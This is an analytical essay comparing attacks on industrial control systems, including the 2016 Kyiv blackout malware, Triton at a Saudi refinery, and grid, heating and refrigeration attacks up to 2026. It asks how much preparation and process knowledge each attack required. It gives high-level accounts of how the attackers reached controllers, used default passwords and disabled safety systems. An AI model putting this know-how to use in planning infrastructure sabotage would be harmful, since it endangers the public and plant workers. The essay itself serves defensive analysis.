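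Causing a large blackout also takes more knowledge than opening breakers. In simulations of a large North American grid, Salazar and colleagues found that an attacker who opened every breaker under one company's control might not cause a blackout. If the company's territory contains about as much generation as demand, disconnecting both leaves the rest of the grid in balance. The simulated grid was far larger than the part the hackers reached in Kyiv, but the result shows that an attacker with reliable tools would still need to understand the particular network.

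Breaking into Ukrenergo took much less skill. The hackers relied on stolen passwords, standard Windows functions and a freely available program for extracting more passwords. Slowik writes that the techniques would be "recognizable even to a junior penetration tester", someone companies hire to test their defences. Investigators also recovered a custom-built program for remote access, but Slowik found no sign that the hackers used or needed it to deploy the malware.

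### The attempt to disable the relays

The 2016 attack caused a blackout of only an hour, which seemed a small effect for such elaborate malware. In a 2019 paper for Dragos, Slowik argued that cutting the power was only the first step. The hackers had also brought a tool for disabling protective relays. With the relays disabled, he argued, the operators' own attempt to restore power could have damaged the station.

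*New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction* (Greenberg, 2019) describes the sequence of events that Dragos reconstructed from the network logs. The malware opened the breakers, and about an hour later it disabled the station's computers so that staff could not see the state of the equipment. The hackers then used the relay tool against four relays. They apparently expected engineers to rush to restore power by hand, unaware that the relays would no longer disconnect a line or transformer carrying too much current. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* quotes Dragos as saying that the outage might then have lasted "months or longer".

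This part failed because of a programming mistake. The tool correctly composed the message to disable a relay but sent it to the wrong network addresses. The targets were built into the program, so the hackers could not correct the error during the attack. Slowik called the tool "effectively useless". The mistake had nothing to do with power engineering, and almost any trial on a real relay should have revealed it. Whoever wrote the tool either did not test it or tested it under conditions that hid the fault.

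The plan might have failed anyway. According to Greenberg, the operators may have restored power before the relay tool ran. This is likely, because they began restoring power within 30 minutes and finished in little more than an hour. The tool came after the wiping component, which started about an hour into the attack by Greenberg's account and two hours into it in the samples Slowik examined. If the hackers expected a recovery as slow as the one in 2015, they set the tool to run too late. Backup relays might also have protected the equipment. The manufacturer of the targeted relays had issued a fix for the flaw in 2015, though many utilities had not installed it.

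Slowik inferred the hackers' aim from their tools and the order in which they used them. No intercepted instructions or confession supports the theory. The evidence also allows a less alarming reading, which Slowik favoured in 2018. Slowik then grouped the relay tool with other measures for impeding recovery and noted that disabling the relays could hinder the operators' control of the station. The later theory better explains why the hackers would disable protection after a blackout, when there was no current for it to interrupt. It is the most plausible account so far, but it does not establish that the attack would have damaged anything. SecurityWeek reports that Slowik was also unsure, because other safeguards might have prevented the damage.

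Some separate evidence suggests that the hackers were willing to harm equipment. One module repeatedly opened and closed breakers, which Salazar and colleagues think may have been meant to damage the breakers or attached equipment as well as cut the power. But nobody has reported such damage in Kyiv, and the attack's known result, like that of 2015, was disruption.

### Dating the two preparations

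The evidence fixes the dates of the break-ins much better than those of the engineering.

| Preparation stage | 2015 attack | 2016 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining access | Phishing from about March 2015; inside for more than six months; date of reaching the control networks unknown | Phishing possibly from January 2016; in the office network by October; in the control network by 1 December |
| Learning the process | Undated, but within the months of access; three sets of control software to learn | Study of protocols and equipment undated; detailed survey of the control network 12–15 December |
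| Building and testing the attack | Altered device software ready before 23 December; testing inferred | Malware development undated; hackers placed it on 16–17 December |
| Waiting for a decision to act | No known period | No known period, apart from a short timer at the end |

The 2015 blackout came about nine months after the first emails. Maschmeyer counts 19 months, starting in 2014, presumably to include earlier activity by the same hackers. Nine months is a better guide to how long the attack on these three companies took to prepare, but it may still be too long. The emails were part of a wider campaign against many Ukrainian organisations, and E-ISAC and SANS do not know whether the hackers planned a blackout from the start or thought of it after they had got in. The hackers also struck all three companies together, so they may have finished preparing at one and waited until they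 were ready at the others.

The logs for 2016 show a blackout only sixteen days after the hackers entered the control network. On 1 December they created new accounts on a computer there and turned off its event logging within about a minute, which suggests that they used a prepared script. The logs record little for the next eleven days. On 12 December the hackers tried a password on more than 100 computers whose names they already knew. Slowik concludes that they had been exploring in the meantime, and the logs probably missed that work.

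Sixteen days was enough time to install the malware but hardly enough to create it. Salazar and colleagues found fixed details in the code that suggest its developers had copied messages from network traffic recorded in working substations. The recordings may have come from another utility, a laboratory or an earlier intrusion that left no surviving trace. According to Slowik, the group behind the 2016 attack may previously have built industrial tools for the hackers who caused the 2015 blackout. The group could have started on the malware before that blackout.

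Automating the attack may have taken longer than the twelve months between the blackouts, or much less. Both blackouts came in the second half of December, when losing electricity harms people more than it would in June. That could be a coincidence, but if the hackers wanted a winter date, they spent part of the year waiting.

### How a better tool produced a shorter blackout

The number of sites is part of the explanation. In 2015 the hackers disconnected dozens of substations belonging to three companies, and ruined the devices that would have let operators reconnect them remotely. Staff had to restore supply over a wide area. In 2016 the hackers disconnected only one substation. It supplied about a fifth of Kyiv, but Ukrenergo could bring it back by hand.

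SecurityWeek reports that the hackers tried to disrupt hundreds of control systems but reached fewer than they intended. The second payload, timed for 20 December, seems to have achieved little, since public accounts describe only one blackout. The developers had compiled it before that blackout, so it wasn't an improvised response to Ukrenergo's quick recovery.

Automation also removed the people who could have noticed what was going wrong. In 2015 a hacker at an operator's screen could see whether a breaker had opened and try something else if it hadn't. The 2016 malware was less able to adjust. One of its modules ignored every reply from the equipment, including error messages, and nobody could change the relay tool's list of targets while it ran. Testing a program against the conditions it will meet can make up for the lack of human judgement, but these developers seem to have tested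 theirs on too little equipment, and perhaps never tested the relay tool at all.

Finally, the plan to cause damage had more steps that depended on each other. The hackers only had to open breakers to cause a blackout, but to cause damage in the way Slowik describes, they also had to keep the operators from seeing the state of the system, disable the right relays and any backups, and do all of it before the staff restored power. A mistake in any of these steps would have left them with an ordinary blackout.

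### What each view makes of the comparison

Those who see missing knowledge and access as strong barriers can point out that a capable state group, with a year's experience of attacking Ukraine's grid, still failed when it tried to cause more than a brief loss of power in 2016. Maschmeyer's trilemma predicts this, since the hackers sought greater intensity and lost control. The malware's dependence on one manufacturer's equipment also supports their view. But the clearest failure, that of the relay tool, does not show that the attackers misunderstood the process. If Slowik is right, the tool's makers understood what protective relays do and when a grid most needs them, but got a network address wrong. The 2015 attack also shows that attackers with access to the operators' screens can cause disruption without most of the process knowledge they would otherwise need.

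Langner's prediction that attack engineering would become software fits the 2016 malware well. Its developers wrote reusable modules for four grid protocols. Programming mistakes are also easier to correct than gaps in understanding of a plant, because a developer can find them on a test bench. According to Salazar and colleagues, the malware's 2022 successor followed the one protocol it used much more faithfully. But the hackers in 2016 still had to break into the utility, map its network and choose the right modules for its equipment. Automation let them act at a set time without operating the controls themselves, but operating the controls had not been their main difficulty in 2015.

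Manual switching ended both blackouts, which those who emphasise plant design can cite as evidence. Backup relays might have been a further barrier in Kyiv, but the relay tool failed, so nobody knows how well the backups would have worked.

The argument from intent is weaker for 2016 than for 2015. In 2015 the hackers controlled breakers at dozens of substations, and no one has found evidence that they tried to damage the machinery there. CISA also found that intruders had entered three other Ukrainian organisations without affecting their operations. Either restraint or a lack of means could explain both findings. If the relay tool used in 2016 was meant to cause damage, Russian state hackers were prepared to wreck part of a capital city's power supply in winter and endanger the workers restoring it, and a programming error and a quick recovery stopped them.

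## What the Triton attack on a safety system required

In Kyiv, hackers tried to disable relays that matter only when something else goes wrong. A safety system has a similar job, and about eight months later investigators found malware in one at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The security company FireEye called the malware Triton, and Dragos called it Trisis. It altered the safety system's controllers, and the system reacted by shutting down production twice. Nobody has reported any damage to the machinery.

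### Why attack a safety system

A safety system takes no part in ordinary production, so disabling it harms nobody until the process becomes dangerous. Industrial Cyber's *TRITON malware ‘will likely continue’ threatening ICS systems, global critical infrastructure sector* reports the FBI's view that Triton could have led to deaths only if the plant had entered an unsafe state. At Buncefield, the high-level switch was already useless before the night of the explosion, but this mattered only once the gauge had also stuck. An attacker who has disabled a safety system must therefore wait for an accident or cause one through the ordinary controls.

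Causing physical damage takes less skill once the emergency shutdown is disabled. Even a crude attack, such as blindly overheating a tank, might then succeed unless a relief valve or another mechanical device stopped it.

An intruder can also use a safety system just to stop the plant. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) rates this much easier than causing damage. The intruder only has to trigger the system when nothing is wrong, or make it behave so oddly that engineers stop trusting it.

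### The two shutdowns

Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) gives the fullest set of dates, drawn from published reports. By 29 May 2017 the intruders had reached a workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. On 2 June they loaded an early version of Triton onto one controller. Within minutes the controller detected a fault and shut down the refinery for a week.

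The company thought this was an equipment failure and sent the controller's main processors to the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, which found nothing wrong with them. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the response, calls the June investigation "insufficient" and says it let the intruders stay in the network for another two months. Schneider replied that its customer had not suspected a cyberattack and that disconnecting the processors had erased their memory.

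A second shutdown began at 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, this time involving six controllers. E&E News, a trade publication that interviewed people familiar with the investigation, reports that control room engineers saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant. They investigated more widely this time and found odd traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations. The oil company Saudi Aramco, which owned 37.5% of Petro Rabigh, sent a team that included Gutmanis, and the team found the malware.

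Idaho National Laboratory says the second outage lasted ten days and cost about $938,000 in revenue. According to E&E News, only part of the complex went offline. A complete shutdown would probably have cost far more, since the company's annual sales of more than $9 billion come to about $1 million an hour.

### How the intruders reached the controllers

The intruders needed no knowledge of oil refining to get in. A badly configured firewall let them into the company's office computers, and they used stolen passwords to reach the engineering workstation. Gutmanis said the plant's design was secure on paper, but the firewalls in the buffer zone between the office and plant networks were poorly configured. The company's antivirus software had flagged traffic from a password-stealing tool.

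The attackers could reach the safety controllers because the workstation connected to both the ordinary control system and the safety system. Dragos explains that many owners link the two systems because shared wiring is cheaper and lets operators see safety readings on their usual screens.

A physical key switch on each controller was the one protection that nobody could change over the network. Engineers could load new code only with the key in the "program" position. Staff should have turned the key back afterwards, but on at least six controllers they had not. Operators saw alarms about this and dismissed them because, according to Idaho National Laboratory, their procedures required them to acknowledge such alarms only once a day. SecurityWeek reports that Schneider believes the malware would not have worked if the plant had followed the recommended procedures.

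### Learning a proprietary controller

Once they could reach the controllers, the attackers had to know how to communicate with them over the proprietary protocol that Schneider's engineering software used. In Dark Reading's *FireEye Finds New Clues in TRITON/TRISIS Attack*, the Dragos researcher Reid Wightman says the attackers seem to have learned about the protocol by reverse-engineering that software, and that they probably needed a controller of their own to build and test the malware. Triton matched the firmware version Petro Rabigh used, which the attackers could not have learned from owning a controller. They presumably got that information from the company's network or from a supplier.

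The attackers also had to alter the controller's built-in software while it was running, and according to Schneider they used a previously unknown flaw to do it. Schneider's account is more reliable than Dragos's December 2017 claim that Triton exploited no flaw, because Dragos had not yet seen all of the malware's files.

An anonymous source in CyberScoop's *Trisis has the security world spooked, stumped and searching for answers* estimated that a professional team would need more than a year to build something comparable to Triton, which the source thought had been worth "millions of dollars" before its discovery. The attackers could have reused some of that work, because thousands of American plants have safety controllers from the same product line. But Dragos thought the attack would be very hard to repeat elsewhere, because engineers configure each safety system for a particular process.

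### Knowing the device and knowing the process

Triton's developers knew the device well enough to communicate with it, change its software and leave themselves a way to return. To cause an explosion or a toxic release, they would also have needed process knowledge, such as which parts of the refinery could fail violently, how to push one of them toward failure, and what else might prevent that failure. Dragos wrote that an attacker would have to find a point where removing the safety function led to damage and no physical protection prevented it. It considered this knowledge "likely not possible to obtain through purely network espionage means". Midnight Blue (2018), a security firm that analyzed the malware, also wrote that judging Triton's effect would require knowledge of that particular plant.

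There is little public evidence that the attackers had this knowledge. FireEye investigators Miller, Brubaker and colleagues report in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* that the attackers gained a foothold in the ordinary control system but did not use it to learn about the plant's operations, steal sensitive information or interfere with the process. After reaching the safety workstation, they spent most of their effort getting Triton to work.

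American prosecutors allege that the attackers had learned enough about the plant's safety shutdown procedures to cause a catastrophic failure, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. But in the article's account, the attackers mostly researched the safety system itself. They read its logs and studied how the workstation communicated with the controllers.

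The attackers' choice of target may not reflect process knowledge. The infected controllers protected dangerous equipment, including burners and a sulfur recovery unit, and Gutmanis said the worst outcome would have been a release of toxic hydrogen sulfide gas. But the attackers could infect only controllers whose keys were in the program position, so they may have ended up in the most dangerous part of the refinery because somebody had left the keys of its controllers in that position.

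The attackers might still have caused a serious accident without studying the process. With the safety system disabled and access to the ordinary controls, they could have disrupted the refinery at random. Such an attack needs much less process knowledge than Stuxnet did, but they could not have predicted whether it would cause an explosion or only open a relief valve.

### Who the attackers were and what they wanted

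Iran was an early suspect because it was hostile to Saudi Arabia and FireEye's team found signs that a group linked to Iran had probed Petro Rabigh's networks. But FireEye's *TRITON Attribution* (October 2018) concluded with high confidence that a Russian government institute in Moscow had supported the intrusion. One clue was that someone had used an internet address registered to the institute to read public reports about Triton. FireEye was less sure who had written the malware, and said it had no specific evidence that the institute had.

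In June 2021 an American grand jury indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, published when a court unsealed the charges in March 2022, says the attackers designed Triton to let the refinery run unsafely while appearing to run normally. Prosecutors have not had to prove these allegations at trial.

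The attackers probably did not intend to cause the shutdowns, which led to their discovery. *TRISIS Takeaways*, by the Dragos analyst Wylie, points out that they could have stopped the plant by much simpler means. Wylie thinks Triton was a tool for keeping access to the safety system, to be used alongside an attack on the ordinary controls. ITPro's *TRITON malware threatens industrial machinery with physical damage* reports that in December 2017 FireEye had "moderate confidence" that the attackers had shut the plant down by accident while developing the ability to cause physical damage.

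The attackers may not have intended to cause that damage soon. Miller and colleagues note that states often prepare such attacks for a possible future conflict. The attackers deleted their tools after use and worked on the controllers outside normal hours. This caution is consistent with long-term preparation, but they would also have tried to avoid discovery if they had planned to attack the following week.

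Another theory, suggested by Gutmanis and by some observers who spoke to E&E News, is that Petro Rabigh was a "testing ground", partly because Russia was on good terms with Saudi Arabia in 2017 and had no obvious reason to attack. The U.S. Department of Justice says that in 2018 the attackers researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them. That might mean the Saudi attack had been a rehearsal, or that the attackers needed a new target after losing the old one.

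The main gap in the evidence for planned damage is that investigators have not reported finding a tool to make the process dangerous. A writer for the SANS Institute expected a "sister capability" that would take over the ordinary control system. The attackers may not have built one yet, or may have kept it elsewhere. The public evidence supports FireEye's view that they were developing a way to cause damage, but not the stronger claim that they had decided to use it at Petro Rabigh.

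### Dating the preparation

| Preparation stage | What is known | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining access | Inside for almost a year before reaching the safety workstation in late May 2017, by FireEye's account | The exact date of entry; prosecutors start the campaign in May 2017 |
| Learning the process | Read the safety system's logs | Any clear sign that they studied how the refinery ran |
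| Building and testing the attack | Malware in development by June 2016; trials on the plant's controllers from 2 June to 4 August 2017 | When work on the controller began, and what tests came before June 2017 |
| Waiting for a decision to act | No known period | Whether anyone planned to act once the malware worked |

The length of the campaign depends mostly on when the attackers got in. Miller and colleagues' account implies that they entered around the middle of 2016, about fourteen months before they were discovered. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, told Dark Reading that they had been inside since 2014. Some of their hacking tools date from 2014, but FireEye says those dates are unrelated to the intrusion it observed. Lee may have had other evidence, but 2016 is the better-supported date. Prosecutors may have started with May 2017 because the earliest activity they could tie to Gladkikh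 was from that month.

The attackers ran Triton on a controller within days of reaching the safety workstation. They must have done most of the work on the device before then, so the months they spent in the company's networks probably overlapped with the months they spent on development. The campaign ended when it was discovered, so outsiders cannot tell how much longer the attackers would have needed to learn the process, or whether they would have waited after that.

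### Why Triton failed

Each of the plant's safety controllers has three processors that run the same program and compare results, so that a fault in one cannot cause a wrong decision. FireEye found that the August shutdown began when the code on these processors failed a comparison check. The check was meant to detect equipment faults, but it also detected the malware's changes. No public account establishes whether the same problem caused the June shutdown.

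The attackers almost certainly knew about the three processors, which are a basic feature of the product. They may not have understood exactly how the check would respond to their changes, which would be a gap in their knowledge of the device, not of oil refining. A long enough trial on a matching controller should have revealed the problem. If Wightman is right that they had a controller to test on, either their trials were too short or their equipment differed from the plant's in an important way. They also had nine weeks after the first shutdown to find out what had gone wrong. Poor testing is therefore the most likely explanation, as it was for the relay tool in Kyiv. Stuxnet's makers tested their attack on their own centrifuges, but these attackers did some of their testing on a working refinery.

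Luck helped the attackers in June, when the processors lost their memory and the company suspected a mechanical fault. In August the malware failed in a way that stopped production. That was lucky for the refinery, because if Triton had worked, the safety system would have appeared normal and the staff might not have learned it was compromised until an emergency.

The safety systems stopped the plant when something was wrong, and one of CyberScoop's sources said that they "worked as they were intended to", but this is weak evidence that a digital safety system can protect itself from an attacker. Once attackers can rewrite a safety controller, its owner can no longer rely on its status reports. If the staff had turned the key switch, it would have kept Triton out however well the malware had been tested. Dragos reported that newer versions of the controller were not susceptible to this attack,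 but plants replace such equipment slowly.

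## Whether attacks since 2022 have needed less preparation

By the best available dates, Stuxnet's makers took about two years to prepare their first attack, Triton's developers at least fourteen months, and the hackers behind Ukraine's 2015 blackout about nine months. Several later attackers seem to have needed less. If preparation times were already falling without AI, a further fall would not by itself show that AI had caused it. No public account of these later attacks reports that AI was used, unlike accounts of the intrusion at Monterrey's water utility in the winter of 2025–26. Still, attackers in 2025 and 2026 could have used a model without investigators noticing.

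### A third blackout in Ukraine

On 10 October 2022, hackers cut power at substations in Ukraine as Russia began several days of missile strikes on the country's infrastructure. Mandiant, a security company that responded to the attack, attributes it to Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence group, in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023). It sees the attack as a development of those in 2015 and 2016. The hackers were inside the victim's network by June and may have had access to the computer that supervised its substations for up to three months. One of their files dates from 23 September. From these dates, Mandiant estimates that they developed the industrial part of the attack in "as little as two months".

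If Langner is right, a group's preparation should get shorter with repetition. Here it apparently fell from about nine months in 2015 to about four in 2022. The 2016 developers had written modules for four grid protocols, but in 2022 the hackers used a program that came with the victim's own control software. That program turned their instructions into messages for the substations, much as the operators' screens had done in 2015. The hackers had to learn one product's command language and find out which breakers to open. This was easier because the victim ran an outdated version of the software that accepted such commands by default, a feature the manufacturer had switched off in new versions since 2014.

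The attack was also less ambitious. The hackers tried to slow the recovery in 2015 and 2016, but in 2022 they seem only to have opened breakers. Two days later they wiped computers in the office network but not the control system. Proska and colleagues think this could mean that different teams failed to coordinate. They link the simpler approach to the faster pace of wartime operations, so the hackers may have chosen speed over effect.

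Mandiant never found out how the hackers first got in, and could not recover the commands they sent. Its public account omits how many people lost power and for how long. The hackers may have had the attack ready for up to three weeks and waited for the missile strikes, although Mandiant lacks the evidence to confirm a link.

Sandworm's 2022 attack was one of at least two attempts on Ukraine's grid that year. In April, attackers tried to black out part of the country with a successor to the 2016 malware, according to the *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, a US programme that studies industrial attacks.

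### Heating in Lviv

On the night of 22 January 2024, in sub-zero weather, hackers disrupted a company that heats apartment buildings in the Ukrainian city of Lviv. According to *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems*, a Dragos study (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024), the hackers made the heating controllers report false measurements, and the system then ran incorrectly. They also replaced the controllers' built-in software with an older version that lacked the monitoring functions the staff relied on. They did not try to destroy the controllers.

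Dragos believes the hackers used FrostyGoop, malware that can read and change stored values in any controller that uses Modbus, an open protocol from 1979. The malware's developers used a freely available code library for the protocol. Nothing in the malware is specific to heating, so its user has to specify which values to change. The hackers in Lviv therefore had to know how one make of controller stored its readings. Some of that information was probably public, since Graham and colleagues cite the manufacturer's configuration instructions.

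The hackers may have entered through a router in April 2023, nine months before the attack. Investigators found activity on three days that April and then none until the hackers stole passwords in November and December. The hackers may have been waiting for winter or working on something else, so the nine months are weak evidence of how hard the heating system was to understand.

Accounts of the damage also differ. Dragos, which got its details from Ukraine's security service, reported that the attack affected more than 600 apartment buildings and that repairs took almost two days. A spokesperson for the same service told The Record, a news site, that about 600 households lost heating and that the company restored service quickly. Trout's *FrostyGoop. A second look at the Lviv heating incident* notes that the industrial security forum SCADASEC, citing Ukrainian sources, also considers the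 event smaller than Dragos reported.

### Poland's wind farms and heating plants

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, they got in through internet-facing firewalls that required only a password. Many devices behind the firewalls still had their default passwords. The attackers loaded corrupted software onto some controllers and deleted essential files from others. The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, but that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

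Investigators traced the attackers' activity at some farms back to 8 December, three weeks before the attack. The corrupted software was labelled as a version that none of the farms used, so some preparation happened elsewhere. The attackers needed to know how to ruin several makes of device, but not how a wind farm works.

The same campaign also targeted a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Intruders were in its network as early as March 2025. They stole passwords and showed particular interest in computers whose names included "scada", a common term for industrial control software. On 29 December, intruders tried to destroy the plant's data, but security software blocked them. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same people were responsible in the spring and in December. If they were, their attack failed despite nine months of access.

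Attackers had more success, after much less time, at a smaller heating plant serving 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces their route from a wind farm, through a private mobile network used by the grid operator, to a plant controller that still had its default password. They began scanning the mobile network on 18 December and connected to three of the plant's PLCs on 25 December. On 29 December they stopped several PLCs and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Staff reset the PLCs and reloaded the control programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

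The shutdown came eleven days after the first scan, a shorter interval than in any of the earlier cases. But the attackers had already broken into the wind farm, and stopping a PLC requires almost no knowledge of the equipment it controls. They also failed to connect to some of the plant's motor drives, probably because their reconnaissance was incomplete.

How much the eleven days matter depends partly on who the attackers were, and investigators disagree. According to The Hacker News (2026), CERT Polska blames a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while ESET and Dragos blame a different one. Sivesind (2026), in *OT/ICS Report*, says Dragos suspects Electrum, the group it holds responsible for the earlier Ukrainian blackouts. If Dragos is right, the attackers had a decade of practice. CERT Polska's suspect is also known as Havex, the name of the malware that spied on thousands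 of industrial sites. If CERT Polska is right, a group that had long preferred spying has turned to sabotage, and its intent may have changed more than its skill.

### Broken compressors and spoiled food

The clearest case of physical damage since 2022 happened at a food plant in Israel in May 2026. Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant* summarizes the findings of Profero, the security company that investigated. The plant had two refrigeration systems. On the older one, the attacker changed only settings and alarm limits, and engineers restored it the same night. On the newer one, the attacker also erased the controller's configuration and overrode the automatic control of some valves. Relief valves vented the refrigerant, and three compressors were destroyed. Engineers took days to rebuild the configuration because they had to trace every wire in the electrical panel.

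The attacker ran no malware on the controllers and, according to Cooling Post, needed only their ordinary settings and "an understanding of thermodynamics". The attacker also changed the limits that should have protected the equipment and locked out the engineers who could have reversed the changes, which suggests some planning and knowledge of what might prevent the damage. The damage itself could still have been luck, since the public account doesn't show that the attacker expected the compressors to fail. The account also gives no preparation time, so we can't tell from this case, the only one in which machinery was destroyed, whether physical damage has become quicker to prepare.

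In October 2026 hackers used the same kind of equipment to set refrigerators and freezers in hundreds of European supermarkets to defrost (Arghire, 2026, *Refrigeration Controller Hack Spoils Food Across European Supermarkets*). The appliances used controllers from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss. Similar attacks hit shops in other countries three weeks later (Zorz, 2026, *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets*). *Supermarket fridge cyberattacks expose refrigeration security risks* (Move the Needle, 2026) reports problems in seven countries on 2 November. Freezers at one Stockholm shop reached 50°C, and a butcher near Antwerp lost meat worth an estimated €15,000.

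These attacks spoiled food but are not known to have broken any machinery, so they count as disruption. The attackers did not need to study each shop, because defrosting is a normal function of such equipment. This resembles Langner's prediction that copycats would attack many similar sites at once and accept some failures. At one Dutch frozen-food store, for example, Danfoss noticed a changed temperature setting and quickly intervened. Euronews' *Hackers probed Europe’s fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (2026) gives the only public clue to the preparation time. Officials were still trying to work out what had happened in early November, according to ABC News' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026).

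### Exposed controllers and unfinished malware

Some intruders need almost no preparation because owners have left their controllers open to the internet. Hacktivists reached the Norwegian dam and the small Polish hydroelectric plant this way in 2025. Help Net Security describes a larger campaign that US agencies have tracked since at least March 2026 and believe is linked to Iran. The intruders install a manufacturer's configuration software on rented computers and use it to connect to controllers in government facilities, water systems and energy companies.

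The FBI found that the intruders had copied project files and changed the data on operators' screens. Help Net Security mentions no physical damage. But project files are among the best sources of process knowledge, and staff who trust a false reading may make a harmful adjustment themselves. The intruders could be preparing for a more serious attack, or they may only want to frighten people.

Many more people read values from exposed controllers than try to change them. Between September and November 2025, the security company Cato Networks counted over 235,000 automated requests to read values from controllers at 14,426 internet addresses. All the attempts to write new values came from a single machine.

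ZionSiphon, the malware aimed at Israeli waterworks, failed for a different reason. According to Help Net Security, the security company Darktrace found that only the component that spread it by USB stick worked. The malware did not fully support any of the three industrial protocols its developers had chosen. Darktrace thought a working version could have raised chlorine levels and water pressure. The developers had picked changes that almost anyone could guess would be harmful, but they had not written commands that a particular plant's controllers would carry out.

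### What separated the attacks that caused harm

| Case | Known preparation | Effect | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian substations, October 2022 | About four months from first known entry; perhaps two for the industrial part | Power cut of unpublished size | One control product and which breakers to open |
| Lviv heating, January 2024 | Up to nine months, with long gaps | Heating lost, for almost two days by Dragos's account | How one make of controller stores its readings |
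| Polish wind and solar farms, December 2025 | At least three weeks | Controllers damaged; generation continued | How to disable several makes of device |
| Large Polish heating plant, December 2025 | Up to nine months | No loss of heat | Mostly office computing |
| Small Polish heating plant, December 2025 | Eleven days from first scan | Turbine stopped briefly; customers unaffected | How to stop common PLCs |
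| Exposed US controllers, since March 2026 | Probably little | Files copied and screens falsified; no damage reported | How to use the manufacturer's software |
| Israeli food plant, May 2026 | Unpublished | Three compressors destroyed | Probably some refrigeration engineering |
| ZionSiphon, 2026 | Unknown | None | Protocols and plant details its developers lacked |
| European supermarkets, October and November 2026 | Probing weeks beforehand | Food spoiled in hundreds of shops | One manufacturer's controllers |

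The length of preparation doesn't explain which attacks caused harm. The attackers who disrupted a physical process all managed to send commands to the controllers that ran it, which ZionSiphon never did. Most of those commands were ones the equipment accepts in normal use. At the Polish wind farms, the attackers reached industrial devices, but the ones they ruined handled communication with the grid operators, and the turbines could run without them. The attackers may have misunderstood what those devices did, or may only have wanted to destroy equipment.

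Process knowledge seems to affect what kind of harm an attack causes more than whether it causes any. Most of the attackers who stopped or disturbed a process needed to know one product and little about the plant. Machinery broke only in the food plant case, which also has the best evidence that the attacker understood the process. This fits the argument of Green and colleagues, but it is a single case, and the attacker needed general knowledge of refrigeration more than secrets about that plant.

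Access was often easy because targets used default passwords, lacked two-factor authentication or left controllers exposed to the internet. Many of these attackers chose poorly protected targets and aims that required little learning. The shorter preparation times therefore do not show that attackers have become much faster at learning unfamiliar processes. Nothing in the table resembles Stuxnet's concealed damage or Triton's attack on a safety system.

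### The mapping of control loops

Dragos believes that attackers are now also doing the slower work of learning how industrial processes operate. Its annual review, as described in Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*, found that several state-aligned groups spent 2025 mapping control loops. They looked for engineering workstations, copied configuration and alarm files, and gathered information about how each process worked. According to TechTarget, Dragos's researchers called this "the removal of the last practical barrier" between having access and causing physical consequences.

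The finding deserves more weight than the conclusion drawn from it. Green and colleagues would expect a serious saboteur to collect configuration and alarm files. But a group that has them still has to find a physical weakness that the plant's protections do not cover, then build and test an attack. Triton's developers probably went wrong in the building and testing. Dragos's claim is more convincing for disruption, because an attacker who wants only to stop a plant can skip most of these steps. Even for disruption, though, obtaining such files was not the last barrier at the small Polish heating plant, where the attackers stopped a turbine with little sign that they had studied the process.

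Some of the mapping was also shallow. Between March and July 2025, a group that Dragos calls Kamacite scanned exposed industrial devices in the United States, including operator screens, motor drives, meters and remote gateways. The choice and order of devices suggested that the group was interested in whole control loops. Dragos found no evidence that it broke into any of the devices. A scan can reveal that a motor drive exists without showing what equipment it runs or what would happen if the drive stopped.

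Dragos also says that groups increasingly divide the work. One group breaks in and hands the access to another with industrial expertise, which, in Sivesind's summary, cuts the time from break-in to physical effect "from weeks to mere days". None of the dated cases in the table was that fast, though the attack on the small Polish plant came close. Specialization could make each attack faster without reducing the total work, because the experts can study a type of equipment while another group looks for a way in.

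In 2025 Dragos was tracking 26 groups that targeted industrial systems, up from 11 in 2019. Dragos may have found some of the additional groups because it had more customers and analysts.

### Counting physical consequences

Waterfall's count of attacks with physical consequences fell by a quarter in 2025, to 57. Ginter and colleagues include only deliberate attacks in manufacturing, building automation, transport and critical infrastructure that became public and led to consequences such as lost production, damaged equipment or injuries. An increase might be expected if the last barrier had fallen that year, but the total is a poor measure of how easily attackers can manipulate a process, because many of the attacks never reached control equipment. Most of the decline was in ransomware attacks. Ginter and colleagues attribute this partly to upheaval among criminal groups and to more gangs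 stealing data without encrypting it.

Attacks by states and hacktivists, who are more likely to intend physical harm, doubled to 14. But several had little to do with industrial controllers. For example, satellite navigation jamming caused a container ship to run aground in the Red Sea, and a Ukrainian attack disabled computers that the Russian military used to reprogram drones. About two-thirds of public incident reports in 2025 gave too little detail to establish how an attack affected operations, so Ginter and colleagues stopped tracking this. Their figures are too limited to establish a reliable trend in attacks on control systems.

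Their definition also leaves out some of the most relevant cases. They treat the Polish wind farms as a near miss because the farms kept generating, and their account of that campaign omits the stopped turbine at the smaller heating plant. They also exclude retail stores, so a similar count for 2026 might leave out the supermarket attacks.

Even a good count would not settle the disagreement quickly, because groups that copied alarm files in 2025 may not use them until a war starts, or ever. But Waterfall's figures show that the activity Dragos describes had not produced a visible wave of physical attacks by the end of that year.

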